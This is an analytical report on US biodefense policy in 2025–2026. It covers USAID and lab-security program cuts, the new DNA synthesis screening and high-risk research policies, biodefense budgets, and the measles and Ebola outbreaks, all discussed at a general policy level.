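USAID paid for much of the routine work that stops outbreaks in poorer countries. When a patient in a remote district has a suspicious fever, someone has to take a blood sample, drive it to a laboratory and pay for the test. If the test is positive, local workers trace the patient's contacts and check them for symptoms, for 21 days in the case of Ebola. A country can lose control of an outbreak if money runs out at any of these steps.

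Trump paused foreign development aid on January 20, 2025, and the State Department soon extended the pause to nearly all the foreign assistance it and USAID funded. Officials allowed exceptions for some lifesaving work. In February, Elon Musk told the cabinet that his cost-cutting team had accidentally canceled Ebola prevention and immediately restored it, but officials who had worked on the Ebola response disputed that the work had fully resumed. On July 1, 2025, USAID stopped running foreign aid, and the State Department took over the remaining programs.

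Unlike the CDC, USAID did not get its outbreak staff back. The Partnership for Public Service wrote that the cuts ended funding for disease testing and contact tracing abroad, and delayed the detection of the 2026 Ebola epidemic in Congo and the response to it. The claim about funding is easier to check than the claim about delay, which is plausible but would require a comparison with earlier epidemics to test. Congo's health system, armed conflict and the species of virus could also have caused delay.

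### Programs to secure foreign laboratories

Two smaller programs worked directly with foreign laboratories. The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program began in 1991 to secure Soviet weapons, and later helped other countries protect collections of dangerous pathogens. The State Department had a similar program. For example, a veterinary institute might keep anthrax samples from local outbreaks in unlocked freezers without a complete inventory. American experts could help it destroy the samples it didn't need, lock up the rest and train staff to notice missing vials.

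This work was biosecurity in the narrow sense, and it cost little compared with responding to an attack. It also helped Americans get to know the scientists who would be the first to see an unusual disease.

The State Department's program depended on foreign aid money, so the January 2025 aid pause covered it. The Pentagon's program used money from the defense budget, which left it less exposed. Even a short pause can do damage if a guard's contract lapses or a trained technician takes another job. But there is little public evidence of what either program had permanently lost by August 2026, partly because governments have good reason not to disclose which of their laboratories are poorly secured.

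### Status in August 2026

| Unit | Function | Cut | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPR | HHS emergency response and the national stockpile | Merger into the CDC, announced March 2025; layoffs of biodefense staff, October 2025 | Still separate; Congress canceled the layoffs, but the number who returned is unclear |
| BARDA | Development of medical countermeasures | Moderna bird flu contract, May 2025; wind-down of 22 mRNA projects, August 2025 | Cuts in force, with a few late-stage contracts allowed to finish |
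| CDC disease detectives | Outbreak investigation | Threatened firings, February 2025; layoff notices, October 2025 | Notices withdrawn within days |
| CDC laboratory fellows | Laboratory safety and testing | Firing of all fellows, February 2025; more notices, October 2025 | Program survived; many October notices withdrawn |
| CDC forecasting and global health | Outbreak modeling and work with other countries | Layoffs in April (global health) and October 2025 | Partly restored, in an agency about a quarter smaller |
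| NIAID | Research on infectious disease | Biodefense dropped as a main aim, January 2026 | New priorities in force; effect on biodefense grants unclear |
| Fort Detrick laboratory | High-containment research | Research halted, April 2025 | Largely inactive at last report, in March 2026 |
| USAID outbreak programs | Testing and contact tracing abroad | Aid pause, January 2025; agency closed, July 2025 | Agency gone; State Department runs what remains |
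| State Department laboratory security | Protection of foreign pathogen collections | Aid pause, January 2025 | Unclear |
| Defense Department threat reduction | Protection of foreign pathogen collections | No confirmed closure | Unclear |

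## Rules on AI, DNA orders and risky research

Rules on DNA orders and risky experiments are meant to make it harder for anyone to create a dangerous pathogen. White House staff write most of these rules, and Biden's staff had finished three sets before they left: an order on AI, a framework for screening DNA orders and a policy on risky research.

Trump revoked the AI order on his first day. In May 2025 he told officials to replace the DNA framework within three months and the research policy within four. Replacing the DNA framework took 18 months, and replacing the research policy took almost 15. Both replacements are stricter as written than Biden's versions, but the new DNA rules won't be fully in force until October 2027.

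### How sellers screen DNA orders

Nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) carry genetic instructions. Biologists who need a particular stretch of DNA often buy it by entering the sequence on a company's website. The company then makes the molecule and mails it. Some laboratories own benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site.

Sellers screen DNA orders before shipping them. They check who the customer is, and software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern," stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing, and the seller ships them. If the software finds a match, a specialist looks more closely, because harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives.

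When the match is real, the seller asks who will use the DNA and for what. A vaccine laboratory at a well-known university can answer easily, but the seller should refuse a customer who has no laboratory and can't explain the order, and may report the order to the FBI. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarizes federal guidance that sellers should verify everyone who will receive a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer. Under the same guidance, makers of benchtop machines should arrange a similar check before the machine produces anything.

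Companies began screening DNA orders without any federal requirement. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software for sellers to use voluntarily. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, later adopted a common protocol for checking sequences and customers. Screening therefore continued after the White House lost its specialists. The government's role was to extend screening to companies that had not volunteered.

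Experts value screening because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. There are also far fewer DNA sellers than laboratories, so a check at the seller covers many people and places little burden on honest customers. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former White House officials called on Congress to make screening mandatory, in an open letter that GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduced. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The signers argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. If they are right, controls on materials become more important, because lack of expertise will stop fewer people.

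### What Biden's staff left behind

Biden's October 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the government when they trained very large AI models and to share the results of safety tests. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so a fairly small model could qualify. Biden also told Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make biological weapons, and had the Pentagon commission a study of the subject from the National Academies.

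The order's most practical biological provision was on DNA screening. Biden gave OSTP 180 days to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund research to make their grantees follow it. He also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to develop technical standards with industry.

Revoking the order in January 2025 ended the reporting requirement but could not undo work agencies had already completed. The main example was the screening framework, which remained in place.

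OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out on April 29, 2024. It was only a recommendation for companies that sold synthetic DNA, but anyone who took federal money for life sciences research had to buy from companies that followed it. A startup funded only by venture capital was not covered. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024) lists the National Science Foundation and the departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy among the agencies that would apply the rule from October 26, 2024. OSTP then gave grantees a grace period until April 2025.

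The framework's weakness was that it didn't require the government to check whether sellers complied. A seller qualified by signing a statement that it did, renewing the statement every year and promising to tell customers if it stopped complying. The technical standard was meant to tighten over time. Sellers were to screen each order in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, until October 13, 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). After that, the stretches would shrink to 50 nucleotides so that the software could recognize shorter pieces.

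Biden's research policy, also from 2024, merged two older sets of rules, one for research whose results someone could misuse and one for experiments that might produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Universities had prepared to apply the combined policy from May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump ordered its replacement on May 5.

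### The May 2025 order and its deadlines

Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* on May 5, 2025. It mainly targeted "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that could have serious consequences for society, such as making a virus spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct virus.

Trump ended federal funding for such research in "countries of concern" such as China, and in other countries with weak oversight. At home he told OSTP to write guidance for suspending it until a new policy was ready. He also set three deadlines, all for the director of OSTP, who had to coordinate with the national security adviser:

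- **90 days (August 3, 2025):** revise or replace the DNA screening framework. No revision appeared until November 5, 2026.
- **120 days (September 2, 2025):** revise or replace the 2024 research policy. The replacement came out on July 28, 2026.
- **180 days (November 1, 2025):** carry out a strategy for risky research and DNA screening outside federally funded laboratories, and propose any laws it would need. Neither a strategy nor a proposal appears in the Congressional Research Service's November 2026 review of federal policy on AI and biosecurity.

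The penalties were much tougher than Biden's. Every life sciences grant would include a term making compliance with the order "material" to payment. That wording lets the government sue a grantee who breaks the rules under the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people it pays. Violators could lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation could count against their university.

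Early reactions were mixed. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, welcomed several of the order's steps against misuse but warned that the order also threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation shared the administration's dislike of letting sellers vouch for themselves. It also asked Congress to write the screening rules into law, because "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening.

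That fear was reasonable. The 2024 framework's grace period had ended only in April, so the framework had been fully in force for a few weeks at most when Trump ordered its replacement. He left it in place in the meantime, but ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* carried a notice that a new version was coming. A seller deciding in late 2025 whether to pay for better software had to guess which rules it would face. Many large companies already screened their orders, so the damage was probably greatest among companies that had been waiting for a firm requirement.

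The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens." The plan called for all federally funded institutions to use DNA sellers with strong screening, and for enforcement instead of voluntary statements. OSTP was to help sellers share information about suspicious customers, and government experts were to test advanced AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. The White House published these proposals less than two weeks before the administration's August deadline, so missing it doesn't look like a loss of interest in screening.

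### The research policy of July 2026

OSTP approved the new research policy on July 20, 2026, and the administration released it on July 28. The 12-page policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and for what it calls "international research of concern." HHS said the second ban covers countries or institutions without adequate safety and security standards, and that work on vaccines, drugs and tests could continue under safeguards.

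Under the new policy, officials decide whether research is risky based on what an experiment could lead to, whereas older rules relied partly on a list of pathogens. An unlisted virus can therefore fall under the policy if a researcher plans to make it spread more easily. This is an improvement in principle, because a list is always somewhat out of date. But predicting an experiment's consequences takes more judgment than looking up a pathogen on a list.

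ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* requires researchers, institutions and funding agencies to each review a project and attest that it is outside the banned categories before work starts. An independent body with a public role will review potentially dangerous projects. The attestations are still a kind of self-reporting, which the White House had criticized in Biden's policy. The outside reviewers and the penalties are stronger safeguards, so the policy's effectiveness depends heavily on who the reviewers are and how many projects reach them.

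Under the policy, OSTP will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy does not ban purely computational research, even when a scientist uses software to design a new form of biological agent, unless the work involves an "entity of concern," such as an organization in a hostile country. The policy also applies if a grant proposal includes plans to build the designed agent in a laboratory and the result would count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

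This line is easy to administer and protects much useful work, since the same kinds of software help design drugs. Many designs made on a computer would also fail in a laboratory. The argument against it is that a digital design is easy to copy, and a grantee who publishes one can't control who tries to build it. The monitoring group is a sensible response to this uncertainty, but someone has to organize an interagency group's meetings and follow up afterwards, and the White House had few people left to do that.

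Scientists disagreed about whether the policy was too strict, partly because they couldn't tell how agencies would apply it. ASPR presents it as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive." Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought it was meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases.

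Lipsitch supports the policy's aim, which makes his criticism more telling than Gronvall's. Her claim about motive is harder to prove, and the exemptions for vaccines and treatments count against it. The policy could have a chilling effect even if nobody intended one, because a university that could lose its federal life sciences funding over one researcher's misjudgment has good reason to turn down projects that the policy would allow.

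### The DNA screening policy of November 2026

The White House released its *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the most detailed account of the policy and calls the system workable. Like Biden's framework, the policy binds recipients of federal life sciences money, whether they receive it directly or through another grantee. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers."

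Sellers can no longer certify themselves. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and verify the services that screen orders. It will also try to find weaknesses in sellers' checks. HHS will work with the Department of Agriculture to publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff.

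| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Proof that a seller screens | The seller's own signed statement | Screening service verified by NIST; public list of approved suppliers |
| Length of DNA screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on sales | Checks on sales, and the machine must refuse unauthorized jobs |
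| Suspicious orders | Sellers asked to report them | Screening services and sellers must report them |
| Penalties | Ordinary funding conditions | Fraud law, loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| In full force | April 2025 | October 2027 |

Most experts quoted in the journal Science saw progress, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of the journal's report. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening a real advance, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was glad that the government had started to act. But Esvelt found some of the policy's key terms vague and expected it to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

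The 50-nucleotide standard will arrive later than it would have under Biden's framework, which set it for October 2026, a year before the new policy takes full effect. Under that framework, sellers would have certified their own compliance, so some might have signed the form without meeting the standard. The new policy's verification is probably worth the delay, but the administration could have kept the October 2026 date while it built the new system.

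NIST may also struggle to carry out its duties, which depend on "the availability of funding." Endy wasn't sure the money would arrive, even though the agency has to do much of the work quickly. If NIST falls behind, the list of approved suppliers could be short or late, and laboratories might have trouble buying ordinary DNA. The policy also applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but doesn't require them to, which worried Gronvall.

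The critics' main complaint is that buyers without federal funds, such as private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals, can still use any seller. The policy was meant to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for doing this.

The rule may lead companies to screen more orders than it covers. A company that sells to both universities and private firms will probably find it simpler to screen everybody, and Esvelt hopes that sellers will do so. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, similarly argues that foreign sellers may adopt American standards to keep American customers. These incentives apply only to companies that want federally funded business. The sellers that most need a rule are those that serve only private customers, because they have little reason to pay for screening and can charge less than competitors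 that do.

The White House can't close this gap with grant conditions. The only federal biosafety rules that apply to everyone and carry enforceable legal penalties cover a specific list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Nearly all other rules apply only to those who take federal money. The new policy applies to people who sell and buy DNA, so it places no new duties on developers of AI models and biological design software.

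Congress has had several chances to go further. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require every company selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and tests, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from AEI, a conservative research institute. Major American sellers support a law for the whole market, which makes sense because they already pay for screening. Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that companies might shape the law to suit themselves. Large sellers could, for instance, favor standards that smaller rivals can't afford. This risk is a reason for NIST to set the standards, but it only weakly supports leaving private orders outside the law.

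### Did the loss of staff cause the delays?

A former official told NOTUS that the deadlines were missed because of turnover at the NSC and OSTP. The White House, however, called both of Biden's 2024 policies inadequate in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, a fact sheet issued with the May 2025 order, and blamed their reliance on self-reporting. On this view, the rules took time because they needed strengthening.

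The White House was right that self-certification made the DNA framework weak. Outside experts shared this objection, and the 2026 policy fixes the problem. Such a system is also harder to write than one based on self-certification, since officials had to decide how NIST would verify the screening services and what a benchtop machine should do when it is offline.

But this explains only why Trump wanted new rules. It doesn't explain the delay, because he had already judged the old rules inadequate when he set the deadlines. If they did "fail to protect Americans," in the fact sheet's words, leaving the DNA framework in place for 15 months past the deadline is even harder to defend.

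As a rough comparison, Biden's staff had 180 days to write the 2024 framework and finished almost exactly on time, with earlier health department guidance to build on. Trump allowed half as long for a more demanding job, so even a full team might well have missed the August date. If a verified system takes twice as long to write as one based on signed statements, a team that started in May 2025 would have finished around May 2026, six months before the policy came out.

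The dates fit the staffing explanation well. Trump signed the order four days after removing the national security adviser, with whom OSTP had to work, and Gerald Parker resigned just before the DNA deadline. Several agencies had to agree on both policies, and the NSC had almost nobody left to coordinate them. Less public evidence is available about OSTP, which had the lead but has not published turnover figures for its biosecurity staff.

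Other causes probably contributed. The government shutdown in the fall of 2025 lasted about six weeks, and scientists have argued for years over where to draw the line on gain-of-function research. The White House finished the research policy only about three weeks after Rachel Idowu and Sara Brenner took up their posts, so most of the drafting must have happened without them. The DNA policy came four months after they arrived, but by then AI companies were also pressing for mandatory screening.

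Turnover was therefore probably an important cause of the delays, especially for the DNA policy, but nobody has shown how many months it added. The direct evidence is one anonymous former official's account. The White House's explanation is also compatible with turnover causing delays, because more ambitious rules take more people to write.

The delay to the research policy mainly hurt scientists whose projects were waiting for a decision, because the domestic suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research could continue in the meantime. The late DNA policy, by contrast, left a safeguard weaker than the administration itself thought it should be.

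Vacancies on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which Parker chaired under Biden, left the government with less outside expertise. Its 2023 recommendations had helped shape the 2024 research policy. The board is separate from ASPR's National Biodefense Science Board.

The vacancies probably did not cause the missed deadlines, since the board only gives advice and Trump's order gave it no role in writing the new rules. But the vacancies may have affected the quality of the rules. Lipsitch complained that agencies could interpret the research policy in very different ways, and a full board of working scientists would have been well placed to point that out in a draft.

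## Spending, outbreaks and the dispute over preparedness

Missed deadlines and empty offices are signs that the White House lost capacity, but they don't prove that the country became less able to handle an outbreak or an attack. Both sides of that dispute cite the government's spending and its handling of outbreaks in 2025 and 2026. Spending changed little through 2026, mainly because Congress refused most of the cuts Trump requested. The outbreaks, especially the Ebola epidemic, are better evidence of harm, but each also had other causes.

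### How to count biodefense spending

The Council on Strategic Risks, a security research institute in Washington, published two budget analyses that the Post summarized in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In one, the council found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. In the other, it concluded that Trump's latest budget request did not match what his administration said about biosecurity. The Post gave no dollar totals for either.

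Since at least 2023, the council has tried to make the government's total investment in biodefense easier to see. *Introducing CSR’s new Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (Regan, 2023) presented a tool for doing so. The total is hard to see because the government has no single biodefense budget. *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2018) explains that each agency negotiates its own request with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and each congressional subcommittee funds only the programs it oversees. Anyone who wants a total must go through the departments one at a time and decide what qualifies. A laboratory that tests for both anthrax and seasonal flu, for instance, could count in full, in part or not at all.

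OMB made an official count for the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023). It asked agencies to identify every program that supported the National Biodefense Strategy and to estimate the biodefense share of programs with several purposes. The count left out classified spending and emergency money for COVID-19. It predates the 2024 peak, but it gives a good idea of how large each department's part is:

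| Department or agency | Enacted for 2022 | Biden's request for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | $8,237 million | $6,689 million |
| Defense | $1,315 million | $1,720 million |
| USAID | $1,156 million | $1,217 million |
| Agriculture | $527 million | $593 million |
| Homeland Security | $429 million | $355 million |
| FBI | $84 million | $79 million |
| Veterans Affairs | $71 million | $72 million |
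| State | $61 million | $314 million |
| Energy | $51 million | $100 million |
| All others | $123 million | $134 million |
| Total | $12,055 million | $11,273 million |

Biden's request was $782 million lower than the previous year's spending, although his administration was building up its biosecurity staff at the time. OMB attributed the drop partly to the end of a surge in COVID-19 work and to the timing of stockpile contracts, which can put several years' costs into a single year. A slight fall in 2025 could have similarly routine causes, so it is weak evidence that Trump had changed policy.

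The total also depends on what biodefense means. Mauroni, in *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, argues that only the military does biodefense, and that public health officials have borrowed the word to get more funding. That definition would exclude nearly 90 percent of the 2022 total. It seems too narrow, since emergency room doctors would probably be the first to notice an attack on a city. But Mauroni is right that health programs make up most of the total, and some of them have little to do with weapons.

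### What Trump requested and what Congress approved

Trump had little influence on the budget for his first months in office. Fiscal year 2025 began under Biden in October 2024, and Congress funded most programs at about their 2024 levels. For 2026, Trump proposed large cuts to health and research agencies. Congress "largely rejected or at least mitigated" the research cuts, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). It also turned down many of his proposed reorganizations, which he requested again for 2027, according to Federal News Network's *Trump's 2027 budget request doubles down on agency reorganizations panned by Congress* (2026).

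The main health accounts followed that pattern. The figures below come from ASPR's *FY2026 Operating Plan* (2026), the American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page* (2021, updated May 2026), and AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026).

| Account | 2025 | 2026 | Trump's request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID, all research | $6,500 million | $6,500 million | $4,750 million |
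| ASPR, total | $3,635 million | $3,693 million | About $3,337 million |
| BARDA, within ASPR | $1,015 million | $1,050 million | $654 million |
| CDC preparedness and response | $938 million | $913 million | $489 million |
| CDC emerging and animal-borne diseases | $760 million | $781 million | $928 million |
| CDC global health | $692 million | $692 million | $664 million |

In 2026 Congress raised the Strategic National Stockpile's budget from $980 million to $1 billion, and that of Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures against deliberate attacks, from $825 million to $850 million. ASPR's total budget grew by 1.6 percent, which was probably less than inflation. Funding for the work of Homeland Security's former weapons of mass destruction office fell by 8 percent.

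Funding for the Pentagon's program for the advanced development of chemical and biological defenses also changed little. The program received $247 million in 2024 and $233 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, and the administration requested $247 million for 2026.

The 2027 request is more worrying, although some of its cuts may be smaller than they look. The proposed reductions to BARDA and to a $240 million hospital preparedness program add up to about $636 million, but ASPR as a whole would lose only $356 million, so other parts of ASPR must gain about $280 million. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* includes a new budget line for salaries and central costs, which may be one reason. If BARDA's staff costs moved there, BARDA would lose less than the table suggests. This is a good example of the council's complaint that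 reorganizations were "clouding budgetary transparency."

The administration wants to end the grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies and shift that work to a CDC program for state and local health departments. It also wants to cut the CDC's preparedness account nearly in half, so health departments would have to take on the extra work with much less money.

The administration requested a $147 million increase for emerging diseases. The CDC said its request would help it concentrate on its core mission, with "targeted increases" for early warning and detection. This is a reasonable priority, and it counts against the claim that the administration wanted to cut everything, but the increase would replace only about a third of what the preparedness account would lose.

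A budget request shows what a president wants, but Congress often ignores it. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to cut the Pentagon's program for securing dangerous pathogens abroad by 38 percent, and Congress refused. A year later Biden proposed a 45 percent cut to the same program, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*. Lawfare reported that the Pentagon went further in March 2025 and asked its agencies that counter chemical and biological threats for options ranging from a 25 percent cut to complete dismantling, though the request did not commit it to any of them.

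### Why the totals miss the White House

Eliminating the White House biosecurity team would have no visible effect on these totals. If each of the 30 people the Post's sources counted cost $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, the team would cost $7.5 million, less than 0.1% of the 2022 total. OSTP's entire budget, which covers every scientific subject, is about $8 million a year.

The real savings were probably even smaller, because agencies often keep paying officials they detail to the White House. When the White House sends a CDC epidemiologist back to Atlanta, the government still employs and pays that person but has one fewer person arranging meetings between departments. The budget can therefore stay nearly flat even when almost the whole team is lost.

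Budget totals can also hide losses at the agencies, because Congress approves money that agencies may spend late, spend differently or not spend at all. BARDA's budget, for instance, rose in 2026, just after it had wound down mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. NOTUS's *Billions in Taxpayer Dollars Have Become Virtually Untraceable* reports that spending data were outdated and conflicting, and that in many cases there was no public evidence that agencies were spending the money. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican who helps write the spending bills, told NOTUS that she learned of some changes from the newspaper.

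The gap may be widest for programs abroad. USAID, which the administration later closed, accounted for almost a tenth of OMB's 2022 total. Trump requested $3.8 billion for the main global health account for 2026, down from $10 billion, according to KFF's *White House Releases FY26 Budget Request*. Much of that account pays for work on HIV and malaria, so it is a poor measure of biodefense. CIDRAP's *Advocates, lawmakers call for release of congressionally approved global health funds* indicates that even money Congress approved could be held up. If the council counted what Congress approved, the "slight" decline it reported may understate how much outbreak work abroad stopped.

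### Five outbreaks

NOTUS listed four outbreaks the administration had faced since it emptied the pandemic office: measles, hantavirus on a cruise ship, Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a parasite in lettuce that made thousands of people ill. The administration also faced a bird flu outbreak that began under Biden.

CBS News' *New disease threats follow Trump administration's health program cuts* (2026) links the cuts to threats ranging from screwworm, a parasitic fly, to flesh-eating bacteria off Long Island. The bacteria would have been in the water regardless of who was president. The cuts could have affected how quickly officials found a threat, warned people and agreed on what to do, so that speed is a better measure of their effect than whether a threat appeared.

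Bird flu does not clearly support the critics' argument. Losing OPPR's regular meetings between agencies can't have helped, but the virus had already spread through dairy herds in 2024, when the office had its largest staff. It was still causing outbreaks in the Pacific Northwest in November 2026, according to Pandora Report's *Future-Proofing Biosecurity* (2026). Even excellent coordination would not stop wild birds from bringing the virus to farms.

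The evidence about hantavirus and the lettuce parasite is thinner. NOTUS named both as tests but did not identify a late decision or an unsettled dispute in either case. The CDC laboratory that identifies parasite outbreaks had lost most of its staff in 2025, which could well have slowed the investigation, but a full White House staff would not have fixed a lack of laboratory capacity.

### Measles

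Forty-one states and New York City had reported 1,648 measles cases in 2025 by October 28, according to *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025). Health officials had identified 43 outbreaks by mid-October, compared with 16 in all of 2024.

Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, told Feller that the administration had no working national command structure for health emergencies. Under such a structure, one official sets priorities, and states know whom to ask for vaccine, laboratory help or extra staff. Benjamin also said layoffs and funding cuts had complicated the measles response. His association represents public health workers, many of whom were losing their jobs, but he was also well placed to hear what states could not get.

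The funding cuts could affect measles outbreaks more directly than the missing command structure could. In March 2025 HHS moved to take back $11.4 billion in COVID-19 money from state and local health agencies and other recipients. Minnesota expected to lose $226 million, close vaccine clinics and cut 170 jobs. Courts later protected the money in states that sued, so the damage varied from place to place.

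Low vaccination explains much more of the measles outbreak than poor coordination does. Measles spreads so easily that about 95 percent of a community must be immune to stop it, and many American communities had fallen below that level before 2025. The large outbreak in West Texas began in January 2025, before the main layoffs. Canada, which had not dismantled its public health agencies, had more than 5,000 cases that year, far more than the United States relative to its population.

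States also lead the response to measles, and the vaccine and the advice have been familiar for decades. A White House office could have helped move staff and vaccine between states, but it could not have quickly persuaded reluctant parents. Measles is a better test of vaccine policy, where Kennedy's long record of questioning vaccines matters more than the size of the NSC staff.

### Ebola

The Ebola epidemic is a much better test because the response required several departments to act together. The State Department deals with Congo's government, the CDC sends epidemiologists, HHS looks for drugs, and Homeland Security handles travelers. A former official told NOTUS that agencies can struggle to coordinate alone, and that "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge."

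The White House had nobody whose main job was to coordinate the response for about seven weeks, from Congo's first confirmed Ebola cases until Sara Brenner took over OPPR. KFF's researchers, who have less at stake than former officials, were also concerned about coordination. By late July the epidemic was on track to become the largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded.

Seven weeks is not slow by past standards, since Obama named his Ebola coordinator about seven months after health authorities announced the West African epidemic. But the Trump administration had less excuse for the gap, because it had inherited a directorate meant to ensure that the next response would not start from scratch and had let it lose its staff.

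It is much less certain that the gap made the epidemic worse, given the quick start to the American response, the lack of a vaccine and the fighting in Congo. The closure of USAID probably did more harm than the White House vacancies, because it cut off money for contact tracing. An NSC director could have noticed that nobody was paying the local tracers and pressed the State Department to pay them, but could not have done the tracers' work.

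The coordination gap is therefore well documented, but not its effect on the number of cases. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to identify decisions that waited for someone in authority, such as decisions about a shipment of tests or a dispute over flights, and calculate how many infections occurred during each delay. None of the officials who criticized the response has published such an account.

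### Is the country less prepared?

Paul Friedrichs, who led OPPR under Biden, told the Post that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the nation less prepared. All five former health officials who spoke to NOTUS about the office's small staff said the country risked being underprepared for future threats. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told Feller that the country was already less prepared for a biological attack and could fall years behind, because research cuts were also driving away future scientists.

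Friedrichs is very probably right about the parts of government he knew best. A White House with one or two specialists can't plan for as many emergencies as one with 15 or 20. He knows what the larger staff did each day, though he was also defending an office he had built. His word "unquestionably" is too strong for the country as a whole, since preparedness also includes stockpiles, hospitals and state health departments, some of which changed little.

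Some of the bleaker assessments include cuts that never took effect. In a December 2025 article, Feller wrote that ASPR had been "subsumed under the CDC" and that an entire class of the CDC's disease detectives had been fired, but the merger had stalled and the detectives had kept their jobs. An expert who relied on the announcements would reasonably have overestimated the damage.

A commentary in Just Security describes American biodefense as a series of layers, including USAID's programs abroad, the NSC's coordination and the CDC's partnerships. It credits this system with stopping dozens of threats under Biden that most Americans never heard of. Having layers makes sense because a second layer can catch what the first one misses. But this argument is harder to check than the other critics' arguments, because nobody can count the epidemics that didn't happen, and some of those threats might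 have faded on their own.

The biosecurity system also had serious weaknesses before Trump returned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the system cannot detect and respond to certain kinds of threat because of how it is structured. If so, restoring the 2024 staff would not be enough, though losing them still made the problem harder to fix.

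### The administration's defense

The White House told the Post that its commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing" and that it had been developing policy for more than a year. In July 2026 a spokesperson told NOTUS that the health agencies were improving preparedness through innovation and better science. The agencies were also, according to the statement, restricting dangerous research and learning from what the spokesperson called Biden's damaging lockdowns and vaccine mandates.

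The claim about policy has since become stronger, because the White House eventually finished its rules on risky research and DNA orders. But neither statement explains who coordinated the agencies while the White House offices were empty. The lockdowns and mandates are also a poor reason to do without specialists, since a president who wants to avoid those measures needs people who can suggest alternatives.

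An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner praised the administration for focusing the CDC on dangerous pathogens and making ASPR the "backbone of biodefense." Trump's 2027 budget request doesn't support the second claim, because it would cut ASPR by almost 10 percent.

### Robert O'Brien and the stockpile

Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien blames Biden. He argues that the Biden administration planned to cut or eliminate stockpile purchases of some countermeasures, including anthrax antitoxin, and to shift future spending from biodefense to pandemic preparedness. He cites a GAO finding that Biden's budget request fell well short of the stockpile's needs. In his view, Trump inherited dangerously low supplies and has begun to replenish them.

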